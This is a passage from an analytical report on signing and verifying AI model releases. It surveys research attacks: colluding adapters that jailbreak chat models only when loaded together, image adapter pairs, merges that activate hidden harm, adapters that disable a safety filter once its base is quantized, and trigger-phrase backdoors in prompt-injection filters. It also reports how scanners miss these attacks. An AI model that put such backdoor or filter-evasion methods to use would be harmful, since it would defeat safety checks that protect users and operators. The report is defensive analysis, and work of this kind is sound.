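Das (2026), a researcher at RUDRA Cybersecurity, claims to have built an attack that adds weights to a model instead of changing existing ones. In the abstract of a talk for an OWASP conference in November 2026, Das describes 136 kilobytes of new weights between two layers of a Cisco security model. Das says they act only in response to a hidden phrase and pass a "byte-for-byte hash comparison".

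Das's claim can't be true if the comparison is between digests of the complete original and altered models, because the new weights add bytes. It could be true if the comparison covered only the original weights and ignored anything beside them. An exact-set check removes that weakness. Das doesn't specify the comparison in the abstract, so the claim is too uncertain to count as evidence that attackers can get past a complete manifest.

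### Old files with valid signatures

A signature that covers every file still doesn't show that the files are current. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, tested this with a Python library that saves each model alongside a manifest containing the model's digest and the versions of some of the software it was saved with. The publisher and the user can authenticate the manifest with a shared secret key, in which case anyone who can verify a manifest can also sign one.

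Dhekne ran eight tests, and the library behaved as its design predicts in all of them:

| What the library received | Result |
|---|---|
| A changed model file with its original manifest | Rejected |
| An unsigned manifest with an edited digest | Rejected |
| An unsigned pair in place of a signed one | Rejected |
| A new pair signed with an untrusted key | Rejected |
| A new model file with a new unsigned manifest | Accepted |
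| An unsigned manifest with edited descriptive details | Accepted |
| A new pair signed by someone with the shared key | Accepted |
| An older pair with a valid signature | Accepted |

The last row is a rollback, which Modelstamp can't detect because it has no expiry date or version counter. Dhekne left such checks out of the design and used simple Python objects for the tests, so the result doesn't measure how often rollback happens in AI services. The other attacks in this dispute were also researchers' demonstrations, and none involved an old system prompt or filter being restored alongside a current model in a live service.

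In Dhekne's timings, verifying a 1 GiB file took 3.3 seconds and a 10 MiB file took 0.032 seconds, with speeds between 307 and 312 MiB per second. At that rate, a 140-gigabyte base would take about seven minutes, roughly ten times as long as at the speed McCann measured. A tokenizer, template and system prompt rarely total more than a few tens of megabytes, so including them would add a fraction of a second, which is too little to justify leaving them out. The main drawback of including them is having to sign again whenever someone edits them.

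Supporters of wider coverage also have to decide where to stop, because a model's behaviour can depend on software libraries as well as on its own files. In Modelstamp, a wrong digest prevents loading, but a changed library version produces only a warning by default. In 14 tests, Modelstamp reported the changes classified as relevant to the model under its rules and ignored the others. Dhekne didn't test whether any of the changes affected the model's answers.

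An AI publisher could adopt the same division and avoid rejecting a system after every minor library update. But scripts that build the prompt or rewrite the answer would have to go in the strict category, because Arif and colleagues' attack consisted of such a script and its settings.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Signing only the weights isn't enough if an attacker can write to the other files. The tokenizer and template attacks show this, since each changed a system's behaviour and left the weights intact. It is less clear whether publishers need one signature over the whole set. Apart from Dhekne's test with an old pair, the successful attacks all used altered or newly written files. Signing each file separately would also have exposed those files, provided the attacker had no accepted key.

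A direct experiment would run one attack under four conditions: no signature, a signature on the weights, a separate signature on every file, and one manifest for the whole release. All four should be scored the same way, so that a fall like the one in Arif and colleagues' results couldn't come from the test procedure. The experiment should also include missing files, added files, and authentic files from different releases, because separate signatures and a single manifest should give different results in those cases. Repeating it with an attacker who has a valid key would show how much of the protection depends on an honest signer.

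A survey could show how common the problem is. According to Fogel and colleagues' chat-template study, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates. Researchers could compare those templates with the model makers' originals. If nearly all the differences were harmless, leaving templates unsigned would look like a small risk in practice, even though the attack is possible. Finding many broken or malicious templates would make the case for signing them much stronger.

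The most useful evidence about rollback would be a company's own account of an incident in which old instructions or an old filter came back into use with a current model. The account would need to identify which files were running and which checks they had passed. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was a missing version check or an ordinary mistake in a new prompt.

Operators could measure the burden of signing the full bundle by recording how often a legitimate edit to a prompt or template causes the check to fail, how long it takes to get a new signature, and how often staff turn the check off to avoid the delay. If staff turn it off often, a narrower signature that stays in use might protect more systems than a complete one.

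## Whether authentic components can be harmful together

Signing every file makes it possible to detect altered files, but not to detect when two unaltered files, each from its real maker, become harmful once a loader combines them. Model hubs scan uploads one at a time, which makes sense if safe parts normally form a safe set. The opposing view is that safety is a property of the assembled set, so approving each part doesn't show that the whole is safe.

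Researchers have built components that look harmless alone but cause harm when combined. The most direct test of this used two ordinary-looking adapters for chat models.

### Two adapters that pass alone

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) describes an attacker who uploads two adapters to a public repository. The attacker can't change the base model, the repository's scans or the user's software, and only needs somebody to load both adapters on the same base. The attacker can encourage this by presenting the adapters as matching tools or by recommending in the documentation that they be used together.

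Ding, who works at a Mercedes-Benz research centre, made one adapter for writing in Shakespeare's style and one for mathematics. The adapters ran on three open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights, and each was less than 0.5% of the model's size.

Ding then sent each configuration harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, in their ordinary wording and with no trigger phrase. Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier each judged the answers. Each cell gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer, with Llama Guard's figure first and the HarmBench classifier's second.

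| Model and test | Base alone | Style adapter | Maths adapter | Both adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, AdvBench | 1.8 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 98.2 / 80.4 |
| Gemma2-2B, HarmBench | 25.0 / 3.1 | 25.3 / 4.6 | 17.6 / 1.5 | 90.4 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 31.5 / 11.5 | 34.6 / 10.5 | 19.8 / 4.0 | 95.3 / 68.6 |
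| Llama3-8B, AdvBench | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 98.2 / 83.9 |
| Llama3-8B, HarmBench | 26.4 / 5.6 | 16.0 / 0.9 | 21.6 / 1.6 | 90.4 / 60.5 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, neither adapter alone produced a harmful answer to any AdvBench request. When both were loaded, Llama Guard flagged the model's answers to all the requests as harmful, and the classifier flagged 91.1% of them. Results for the other two models were similar.

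The two judges give different estimates of the effect's size. On HarmBench, Llama Guard classified at least a quarter of the unmodified models' answers as harmful, while the classifier put the figure at 3.1% to 11.5%. But both measured a large increase on all three models when the second adapter was present. The AdvBench figures are all multiples of 1/56, which suggests that Ding used 56 requests. Zero out of 56 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the single adapters may be slightly less safe than 0.0% implies.

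Someone who tried either adapter before using it would have had little reason for suspicion. Each predicted the kind of text it was made for better than the base did. In every configuration, the models refused at most 3.4% of harmless requests. Even with both adapters loaded, they scored within one percentage point of the base on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Ding also checked whether any two adapters would have the same effect, using a third adapter for coding that had no hidden purpose. On Llama3-8B, by the HarmBench classifier's count, the results were:

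| Adapters loaded | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Coding | 16.0% |
| Coding and style | 16.4% |
| Coding and maths | 4.3% |
| Style and maths | 60.5% |

The large effect appeared only with the matched pair, so merging adapters alone doesn't explain it. But the coding adapter, which was made without harmful intent, nearly tripled the rate of harmful answers on its own. A developer can evidently weaken a model's refusals by accident, and in this case testing the adapter alone would reveal it.

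Two scanners that examine an adapter's weights without running the model failed to identify the colluding adapters. SafeLoRA compares the weight changes with a direction associated with safety training. Its scores for the two colluding adapters mostly fell between the scores of a benign adapter and a harmful one, which were close together. PEFTGuard, a classifier for adapters with hidden triggers, labelled both colluding adapters as benign. Ding notes that PEFTGuard's training data contained nothing resembling a colluding pair, so a scanner trained on such pairs might do better.

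The attack also works with more parts. With three adapters on Llama3-8B, the rate of harmful answers was 65.4% for the full set and averaged 0.6% for single adapters. Ding doesn't report results for two adapters out of the three, so it is unclear whether a harmful set of three could pass a test of every pair. Pairwise compatibility rules would miss such a set. An attack that needs more adapters is also less likely to succeed, because users are less likely to combine all of them.

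Ding tested only small, older models and combined the adapters only by simple addition. A map of the model's behaviour at different adapter strengths suggests that the effect would survive small changes in the mixture, but Ding didn't measure attack success at other strengths. The adapters' training and the main test used different parts of the same benchmark, AdvBench, so HarmBench is the fairer test, and attack success rates were lower there.

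Ding did not test a signing scheme, and the systems had no safety filter. Llama Guard 3, which is itself a filter, classified all of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to AdvBench as harmful, so it would have blocked them all if it had screened the model's output. A complete release with a working output filter would probably have been much safer than the bare models in the experiment.

### Matched pairs in image models

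*LoRango* (2026) reports a similar attack on Stable Diffusion, a family of open models that turn text into pictures. Users often load several adapters at once, for example one for a character and one for a painting style. A LoRango adapter does its advertised job until the user also loads its partner adapter. The model then draws something the user didn't ask for, such as a different subject or a distorted scene.

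On the SDXL version, the attack succeeded in 98.7% of images with both adapters loaded, and in 2.8% or 3.4% with only one, depending on which. Each figure is based on 3,000 images judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the programmed changes were harmless in themselves. In another test, with violent, sexual and other disturbing content, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time in 17 of 24 cases.

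The adapters showed the hidden behaviour with their own partners but almost never with others. When the team tried every mismatch among four pairs, the behaviour appeared in only 0.50% of trials. Testing an adapter with a few popular companions would therefore reveal very little about how it behaves with its partner.

Matched pairs were also hard to disrupt. They still succeeded in 87% to 99% of trials when four unrelated adapters were loaded alongside them. Without retraining, they succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials on RealVisXL, a different model compatible with SDXL. They also succeeded 95% of the time on SD3 and 80% on FLUX, but the evidence for these newer designs is thinner, with only 20 images each.

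### Models that turn harmful when merged

Developers also merge whole models by adding or averaging the weight changes from two fine-tuned versions of the same base, which gives one model with some of the skills of both. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TrojanMerge, an attack in which the merge itself activates the harm. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful answer, before and after the team altered the two source models.

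| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source model | 3.1 → 26.3 | 1.0 → 23.3 | 25.0 → 23.1 |
| Second source model | 8.1 → 29.0 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 21.9 → 26.2 |
| Merged model | 1.9 → 71.9 | 3.1 → 81.0 | 24.0 → 85.4 |

The merged models gave harmful answers to between 71.9% and 85.4% of requests. TrojanMerge describes the altered source models as about as safe as the originals, but that is true only of the two Mistral models and one of the Llama 3 models. The other three gave harmful answers to between 23% and 29% of requests, up from 8.1% or less. Those three and the Mistral models also lost some general ability, with one Mistral model falling from 64.1% to 48.1% on MMLU. Anyone who compared the altered models with the originals would probably have noticed these changes, so TrojanMerge is weaker evidence than Colluding LoRA that tests of single components miss the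 danger.

Merging the unaltered models, which serve as a control, gave rates between 1.9% and 24.0%. These were close to or below the rates of the source models, so merging unaltered models did little damage, at least in this experiment.

Some merging attacks also need a trigger. In *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a single backdoored image model was enough to make the merged model misclassify any image containing the attacker's pattern. The backdoor was already present in one of the parts, a weakness that *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes with an attack called MergeBackdoor. This attack succeeded no more often than random guessing before the merge, but nearly 100% of the time afterwards. The paper tests image models, text models and large language models on 12 datasets, and reports that even the best-informed detectors found nothing unusual in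 the parts.

### An approved adapter on a compressed base

Quantization can also trigger harm. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments Only Requires a Disguised Adapter*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built adapters that behave normally on a full-precision base but make the attacker's chosen errors once an operator stores the base in four bits. In this attack, which they call QHijack-LoRA, the attacker supplies only the adapter, and the base and quantization software are genuine.

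One of the three adapters turns Llama-3.1-8B into a safety filter. The attack targeted one category of unsafe request, such as requests about controlled drugs. At full precision, the altered filter labelled 7.33% of these requests as safe, the same as the unaltered filter. After quantization with NF4, a common four-bit format, the altered filter's error rate rose to 70.67%, while the unaltered filter's was 7.67%.

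Across five four-bit quantization methods, the altered filter's error rate ranged from 47.67% to 94.00%. The attacker doesn't have to know the operator's exact settings, although the attack's success rate fell as low as 24.67% with settings the attacker hadn't prepared for. Eight-bit quantization gave much more protection. The altered filter's error rate was 12.20%, compared with 6.67% for the honest filter.

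In R2, the attack would replace F2 with a filter that had passed its safety test. When the operator quantized the filter's base to save memory, the filter would let through the requests it was supposed to block.

### What signing does to a harmful pair

In all these attacks, the attacker can sign the files with a genuine key, and nobody alters them afterwards, so every signature is valid. None of the studies tested a signing scheme against its attack, so each scheme's effect has to be inferred from its rules.

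Suppose a publisher offers two releases on the base B2, one with Ding's style adapter and the other with the maths adapter. The publisher has tested both releases and found them harmless. An attacker with write access to a configuration file then edits it so that the loader applies both adapters at once.

- An exact-set check rejects the system, because neither release manifest contains both adapters.
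- An allowlist admits it. Both adapters have to be on the list, since each belongs to a current release.
- Compatibility rules may admit it too. If each adapter's rule is *only on B2, and only with F2 or later*, the pair satisfies both.
- A policy that requires a signed test of the exact set rejects the pair, because nobody has tested it.
- Remote attestation doesn't stop the system from running. If the measurement covers both adapters, a customer will find that it matches neither approved release.

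The third result is a particular problem for people who prefer separate signatures. A rule against loading a second adapter would block the pair, but an adapter's maker normally writes the rules for its use, and here the maker is the attacker. The attacker could also sign a statement that the two adapters work well together. A deployer therefore needs compatibility claims from somebody other than the maker, or its own rule against loading any pair that hasn't been tested together.

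The exact-set check stops protecting users once the publisher approves the pair. If the publisher follows the adapters' documentation, which recommends using both, and signs a new release manifest that names them, every loader that performs the check will accept the harmful system. Only a test of the assembled system can show how it behaves, since the manifest just proves that the publisher chose this set.

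A merged model is a new file, so the publisher has to give it a new signature and can attach a record of its origins. In the TrojanMerge case, that record would accurately list two authentic models from an identified maker, and the merged model would still answer most harmful requests.

How well the manifest protects against QHijack-LoRA depends on when the base model is quantized. If the publisher distributes the base in four-bit form and lists that file's digest, the loader can run only the version the publisher approved. But some loaders quantize the weights as they read them. The files on disk then match the manifest while the running model differs from the one that passed the test, so the manifest must also specify the quantization method and its settings.

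Scale, which the release manifest should already fix, also affects whether a combination is harmful. When Li, Zhang and colleagues merged the altered Llama 3 models at no more than 40% strength, at most about 20% of answers were harmful, compared with 81% at full strength. When Li, Zhu and colleagues cut the scale of their altered filter to three quarters, its average error rate across the five methods fell from 75.34% to 19.27%. A set of components could therefore pass a safety test at a low scale and still be dangerous at a higher one.

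### Testing the set that will run

Harm that needs no trigger is fairly easy to find once somebody tests the right combination of components. Ding's weakest result for a complete pair was with Gemma2-2B on HarmBench, as scored by the classifier. Even there, ten requests would draw an average of about five harmful answers from the pair, compared with 0.3 from the base alone. A publisher who ran even a short standard safety test on the assembled system would probably notice the difference.

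| Attack | What activates the harm | Test most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding LoRA | Loading both adapters | Ordinary harmful requests to the pair |
| LoRango | Loading an adapter with its partner | Ordinary picture requests to the pair |
| TrojanMerge | Merging both models | Ordinary harmful requests to the merged model |
| QHijack-LoRA | Quantizing the base, and a request of the targeted kind | Requests of every kind, on the quantized base |
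| MergeBackdoor | Merging the models, and a trigger in the input | Inputs that happen to contain the trigger |

Li, Zhu and colleagues measured how well such a test works against their own attack. Their audit tests the adapter with the same questions on the full-precision base and the quantized base, and rejects it if too many answers that were correct on the first are wrong on the second. They ran the audit 100 times for each of 15 combinations of task and quantization method. It caught the altered adapter in all 100 runs for 14 combinations and in 99 runs for the other. It wrongly rejected the benign adapter in 4% of runs for one combination, 1% for another, and none for the rest.

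These strong results depend on the audit's questions covering what the attacker targeted. The audit used 60 questions for each category of answer, and the targeted category was among them. For an adapter that chooses which software function to call, the questions covered only eight common functions, so an attacker who targeted a rare function might escape the audit. Li, Zhu and colleagues recommend auditing the combination that will run, and repeating the audit whenever that combination changes.

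A trigger makes testing much harder. In a MergeBackdoor attack, a publisher could test the complete merged model and see normal behaviour because the test requests wouldn't contain the trigger. The publisher would then approve the harmful model in an exact-set manifest, as it would a safe one, and attach an honest test report.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how much depends on guessing the trigger. The study used single adapters, not combinations. The adapters turned a small model into a filter for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The altered filters worked normally unless a request began with a reference to a particular internet standard, in which case they labelled attacks as harmless.

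Lelle tested 34 adapters by putting various phrases before requests and looking for unusual changes in the answers. The method identified every altered adapter when the phrases resembled the trigger. When they didn't, it found 83% to 87%, with no false alarms. However, the results depended on the trigger. A filter that had learned to respond to one internet standard responded to others in the same series 96% of the time, but to similar citations from other bodies only 17% of the time. With a longer trigger made of common words, one of the method's two measures failed entirely.

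A combination could be even harder, because the tester would have to find both the right set of components and the right phrase. None of these studies tested Lelle's method on MergeBackdoor, so its success rate there is unknown.

### How many combinations to test

A model hub that wanted to rule out colluding adapters would face an enormous number of tests. Ding takes the example of a repository with 10,000 adapters. Testing each one alone requires 10,000 tests. The number of pairs is

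10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

and the number of sets of three is about 167 billion. If sets can be of any size, there are 2 to the power of 10,000 of them, and no amount of computing power could test them all.

A hub could conceivably test every pair. If each test took one minute, all 49,995,000 would take 95 years on one machine, or about five weeks on a thousand. But every new adapter would add another 10,000 tests, and testing every set of three would take a thousand machines more than 300 years. The hub would also have to repeat the work for different bases and quantization methods.

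A hub could reduce the number of pairs it tests by starting with those most likely to be harmful. Ding recommends concentrating on risky combinations, and signatures could help to find them. If the 10,000 adapters came from 2,000 makers with five each, only 20,000 pairs would have the same signer for both adapters. An attacker could avoid this check by using two identities, but would still have to persuade people to load both adapters. If the attacker recommended this publicly, the hub would know which pair to test.

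Testing several adapters at once might also help. A group of six adapters contains 15 pairs, and LoRango's pairs usually kept working when loaded with four unrelated adapters. One test of the group could therefore reveal any such pair in it, which would cut the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair among 10,000 adapters to about 3.3 million. Nobody has shown that this works for Colluding LoRA, and loading so many adapters could cause false alarms or hide a weaker effect.

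A deployer needs to test only the sets it runs, so a company with one adapter in each of fifty releases needs fifty tests, regardless of the repository's size. The 49,995,000 pairs are a problem for a hub that wants to guarantee every possible combination, but no deployer needs that guarantee.

That holds only if the loader refuses everything else. If the company allowlists the same fifty adapters individually and the loader can apply two at a time, it could run any of 1,225 untested pairs. An exact-set check limits it to the fifty systems it tested. This keeps the number of necessary tests manageable, although the check can't detect whether a combination is harmful.

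Services that let users choose their own adapters get less benefit from this. A customer of an image service may want a combination that nobody has requested before, so the service can't know to test it in advance. It could test each new set on first use, or offer only a fixed menu of approved sets. If it checks each signature and then loads whatever the customer selects, it has no protection against a pair like LoRango's.

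## What restricting loading to named components costs

An exact-set check keeps testing manageable by refusing every unapproved set, but some of those sets would have been useful. A customer may need an adapter this week that the publisher won't test until next month. A researcher may want to run a base without its filter to find out what the filter does. The third point of dispute is whether the protection is worth these losses.

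Computing digests and signatures takes seconds or minutes, while testing can take months. Restricting loading to named components can also delay an urgent fix, and it gives whoever holds the signing key some control over what other people run.

### The number of sets to approve

Suppose a service has 20 adapters and lets each customer load any one, two or three of them together. The number of possible sets is

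20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350

and with three versions of the base on offer, it rises to 4,050.

In *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), signing the record of a model's digest took about 9 milliseconds, so signing all 4,050 sets would take about 36 seconds. But if the safety test for each set takes an hour, testing them all would take 169 days on one machine. A 21st adapter would add 211 sets for each base, or 633 more hours of testing. A new filter would require testing every set again.

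Many services have far fewer than 4,050 sets to test. According to its *LoRA Adapters* documentation, vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, currently allows one adapter per prompt. Twenty adapters on three bases then make only 60 sets, which take 60 hours to test. Image services are closer to 4,050 because their users often load several adapters at once, but they have to test only the sets customers request. If customers request 200 sets in a year, testing takes 200 hours, and the first customer to request each set waits an hour.

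### Start-up delay

The loader has to hash every byte of the base before running it. At Dhekne's rate of about 310 MiB per second, this takes about seven minutes for a 140 GB base. Gan and Ghodsi's slowest hash function ran at a similar rate, about 330 MB per second, taking 26 seconds to hash their largest model, the 8.6 GB GPT2-XL, on an ordinary processor.

Both figures are for hashing a file from beginning to end. A loader that split the base into 16 parts and hashed them in parallel might need only 27 seconds, if the disk could supply more than 5 GB per second.

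Sentry, a system by Gan and Ghodsi, moves the hashing to the GPU. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, and combines the digests in pairs until one remains. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as a CPU. The largest speedup was for SHA-3, a hash function that CPUs compute slowly. For SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions for, the largest speedup was 52 times.

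A thirtyfold gain would cut the seven minutes to 14 seconds. But GPT2-XL is only a sixteenth the size of a 140 GB base, and the main test processor had 48 GB of memory. The larger base would have to be spread over several processors, which Gan and Ghodsi didn't test.

Sentry also helps with exact sets by checking the weights once they are in GPU memory, so it would detect a file replaced between an earlier check and loading. The publisher would have to put a digest computed with Sentry's method in the manifest, because it differs from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file.

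A server that restarts once a week loses 0.07% of its time to the seven-minute delay. The delay matters more to a service that starts extra machines to meet a sudden rush of customers, so such a service has the most reason to hash in parallel.

### Adapters loaded while a server runs

A vLLM server normally loads its adapters when it starts, but the operator can turn on a setting that lets clients add and remove them while it runs. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* describes a plug-in that fetches an adapter from a local folder or Hugging Face when a request names one the server hasn't loaded. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes a similar feature in its Dynamo serving system. A company with many customers can then add an adapter for one customer without interrupting service to the others.

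vLLM's documented request to add an adapter contains a name and a file path but no digest or signature. A client can also replace an adapter and keep its name. Someone with access to this interface could replace A2 with A1, and customers would keep requesting A2 by name.

vLLM leaves the setting off by default and warns operators not to use it in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. Red Hat (2026), which sells a platform for running models, tells customers to keep the setting out of production altogether. It recommends listing approved adapters in the start-up command, identifying each by digest, and storing them in a private registry.

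Following this advice means restarting the server for each new adapter, which is slow if the loader has to read and hash a very large base again. An exact-set check doesn't inherently require a restart, because a running loader could accept a new signed release manifest, check the new adapter, and apply it to the base already in memory. *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, a guide to KServe, another open-source serving system, lists 50 to 500 MB as the typical adapter size. Checking an adapter that size would take 0.15 to 1.5 seconds at Dhekne's rate, so most of the delay comes from how current serving software works.

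The manifest would have to fix settings besides the adapter's scale. vLLM lets an operator apply an adapter to only some parts of the base, which changes the adapter's effect without changing its file. For one class of models, an operator who serves adapters in two layouts must declare the layout of each. vLLM doesn't verify the declaration, and a wrong one produces garbage output without an error message.

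Some kinds of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good answers, continuously produce new adapter weights and swap them in as the system runs, so nobody could test and approve every version. Such training needs a looser loading rule in an isolated environment, with an exact-set check once the team picks a version to release.

### Quantization and conversion

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues studied the downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). They found a fivefold rise in the use of quantization and a new group of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. An exact-set check rejects all the resulting files unless the manifest lists them, because any conversion changes the digest.

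A digest check rejects a file whose bytes have changed, even if it behaves the same. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026), which presents a faster way to tokenize text, compared public tokenizer files with eleven reference copies. It found 146 repositories whose files were identical to a reference copy and another 48 whose files had different bytes but described the same tokenizer. A digest check would reject those 48, about a quarter of the 194 matches, for no benefit. *Delta Tokenizer* avoids this by recognising the match and running the reference copy instead of the repository's file. An AI publisher could do the same with one approved tokenizer file per release. The comparison must be strict, though. *Delta Tokenizer* accepts a match only if everything else in the tokenizer is the same, including the text of its special markers.

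Quantized weights are harder because their behaviour does change. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines merging an adapter into a base already stored in four bits. In the formats it covers, each weight is a four-bit code multiplied by a scale shared by a small block of weights. The usual method converts the base to higher precision, adds the adapter's changes, and quantizes the result again. This last step recomputes the codes, which make up about 90% of the file.

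Merging an adapter into a four-bit base can almost erase the adapter. On a test of sorting bank customers' questions, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 55.6% after the merge. The quantizer selects the four-bit model closest to the merged weights, which is often the original base because the adapter's changes are smaller than the rounding. If A2 contained the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, an honest engineer could lose much of it by merging A2 into a four-bit B2, with much the same effect as omitting A2. The digest check is useful here because it forces the publisher to look at the converted file again.

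Refusing to merge an adapter into the model can also slow text generation. In one run, each generation step was 24% slower with the adapter applied separately than with a merged model.

### An urgent fix to a filter

Suppose attackers find a phrase that gets past F2, and the publisher writes a corrected filter, F3, within an hour. The loader's exact-set check, which keeps attackers from changing the filter, also blocks F3 until someone signs a release manifest for {B2, A2, F3, P2}. Until then, operators can either run R2 with its known weakness or shut the system down.

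A compatibility rule that allowed *F2 or later* would accept F3 immediately. This is probably the best practical argument for signing components separately, although the same rule would also accept an F3 that the publisher had broken while rushing.

Most of the delay comes from testing and from finding the people who hold the keys. A service with 60 sets could test them all in an hour on 60 machines, but testing 4,050 sets on the same machines would take almost three days. The publisher could sign after a short test and finish the rest later, but the short test might miss a new fault.

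The publisher could avoid some of this delay by testing and signing an emergency release in advance, with a filter that blocks an entire subject such as cybersecurity. When someone finds a weakness in F2, operators could switch to the emergency release immediately and use it until F3 is ready. Customers would lose some legitimate answers for a few days. An attacker who can edit the configuration could also force the switch, which would inconvenience customers but wouldn't bypass the filter.

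### Adapters tied to one base

Apple ties every adapter for its on-device language model to one version of that model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit matches one version of the system model, so a developer whose users have different versions must train an adapter for each. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB. Apple tells developers to host the adapters on a server so that each user downloads only the compatible one, and to evaluate quality and safety for every model version.

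In the running example, this rule blocks A1 on B2 and A2 on B1. As a result, the developer has to repeat training and testing. Apple warns that adapters don't suit every situation because of the work needed to retrain them.

Retraining works only while the platform's owner supports it. Version 26.0.0 of the toolkit is the last, and it doesn't work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems. In the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer who used adapters in several apps asked whether a new version was coming. Someone apparently on Apple's staff replied that the company no longer supports adapters as of version 27.

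In *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple support engineer directed developers to Core AI, which Apple (2026) describes as a framework for running developers' own models on its devices. A developer who wants to keep customised weights would presumably have to supply a complete model instead of a 160 MB adapter. Apple's decision was about product support, not signatures, but a publisher that stopped signing releases with outside adapters would affect adapter makers in the same way.

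### Control of the signing key

Anyone in Apple's developer programme could train an adapter and test it locally, but needed Apple's permission to deploy it in an app. Exact-set signing would give similar power to whoever holds the release key. The key holder could refuse a competitor's adapter or charge for approval. If its manifests expire, it could also stop a working system by not renewing them.

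Whoever controls the loader's list of accepted keys decides whose approval counts, and the cryptography doesn't determine who that is. A hospital that runs its own loader can install its own key and approve any set of components. On a locked device, the manufacturer controls the list. Letting users add keys would restore their freedom to choose components, but an attacker with the same access could add a key too.

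Small deployers can use a simpler check. *Caleta* (2026) describes a system for running language models locally, in which a manifest lists the model's expected size, digest and run settings. The software runs the model only if its size and digest match the manifest. Someone who modifies the model can compute the new digest and edit the manifest without anyone's approval. The check protects against damaged downloads and accidental changes, but not against an attacker who can edit the manifest. *Caleta* treats signed manifests and protected storage as separate requirements.

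### The case for open composition

KServe's guide lists four benefits of combining adapters with a shared base: less storage, many customers on one deployment, lower hardware costs, and the ability to update an adapter without redeploying the base. An exact-set check preserves the first three, because 20 release manifests can name the same base. At the upper end of KServe's figures, a 100 GB base with 20 adapters takes 110 GB, while 20 complete models would take 2,000 GB. The check weakens the fourth benefit because each update needs approval.

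Supporters of open composition also argue that the people who adapt a model often understand a need that its maker doesn't. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 models derived from one IBM language model, many made by open-source developers. If IBM had been required to test each one before anyone could run it, many would probably not exist.

A rule that required approval from the base model's maker would also give some influence back to large companies. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied. Their share fell sharply after the release of the image model Stable Diffusion, when online communities began to build on it and share adapters. In the year to August 2025, unaffiliated users' models made up 33.8% of downloads of models less than a year old.

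Safety research also benefits from unrestricted loading. Ding found the danger of colluding adapters by loading pairs that nobody had approved, and a platform that ran only approved sets would have blocked the experiment.

Download figures don't show that the resulting systems were safe, and even an adapter made in good faith can weaken a model's refusals, as Ding's coding adapter did. OWASP notes that merged models have topped a public leaderboard and that attackers can use merging to get around reviews. The argument for open composition is strongest when people choose components for their own machines and bear the consequences. It is much weaker for a hospital's chatbot, because the patients didn't choose the adapter and can't inspect it.

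### Designs between exact sets and free choice

A publisher can relax the exact-set check in several ways. In the table, a core is the base, filter and prompt of one release, so R1 and R2 have one each. The counts refer to the 54 assemblies that separate signatures allow.

| Design | Accepted | What it readmits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-set check | 2 | Nothing |
| Fixed core with an open adapter slot | 6 | Either adapter, or none, on either core |
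| Delegated signing of adapters | 2 to 4 | An adapter on the other core, once the delegate approves it |
| Signed conversion records | 2, plus converted copies | None of the other 52, but new versions of R1 and R2 |
| Short-lived manifests | 2, plus temporary approvals | Any set the publisher approves for a limited time |
| Separate unrestricted mode | 2 in production, 54 elsewhere | Everything, outside production |

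Leaving the adapter slot open suits a service whose customers bring their own adapters. The loader requires F2 with B2 and P2, so nobody can remove or revert the filter, but it accepts {B2, A1, F2, P2} and {B2, F2, P2}. Requiring an adapter would cut the six assemblies to four. The loader should also allow only one adapter at a time, or it will readmit colluding pairs of adapters. This design is unsuitable if the adapter contains the model's refusal training, because customers can then replace it.

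*Scale-QLoRA* applies a version of this idea inside the weights. It leaves every four-bit code unchanged and trains only the scales, so several customised models can share one signed set of codes. Four such models took up a third of the usual storage. The scales still need their own signature, because they make up roughly a tenth of the file, a far larger share than the BadEngram attack had to change.

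Delegation keeps more of the protection. The publisher gives an adapter team or an outside company a key that is valid only for adapters on a particular core. The delegate signs a statement naming both the adapter and the core, and the loader accepts nothing else in that slot. Each signature readmits only one assembly. If A1 works well on the newer core, the delegate can approve {B2, A1, F2, P2} without waiting for the publisher. Someone who stole the delegate's key could add a harmful adapter but couldn't change the filter. For a company that serves many outside adapters, this design probably gives up the least protection for the flexibility it gains, provided the delegate tests each adapter on the full core.

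A trusted converter can sign a record stating that a quantized file, Q2, came from B2 by a particular method. The loader then accepts {Q2, A2, F2, P2} as a version of R2. This set contains no old adapter or filter, but it does pair an adapter with a compressed base, which is the condition that triggered QHijack-LoRA. The converter should therefore test the whole set after conversion.

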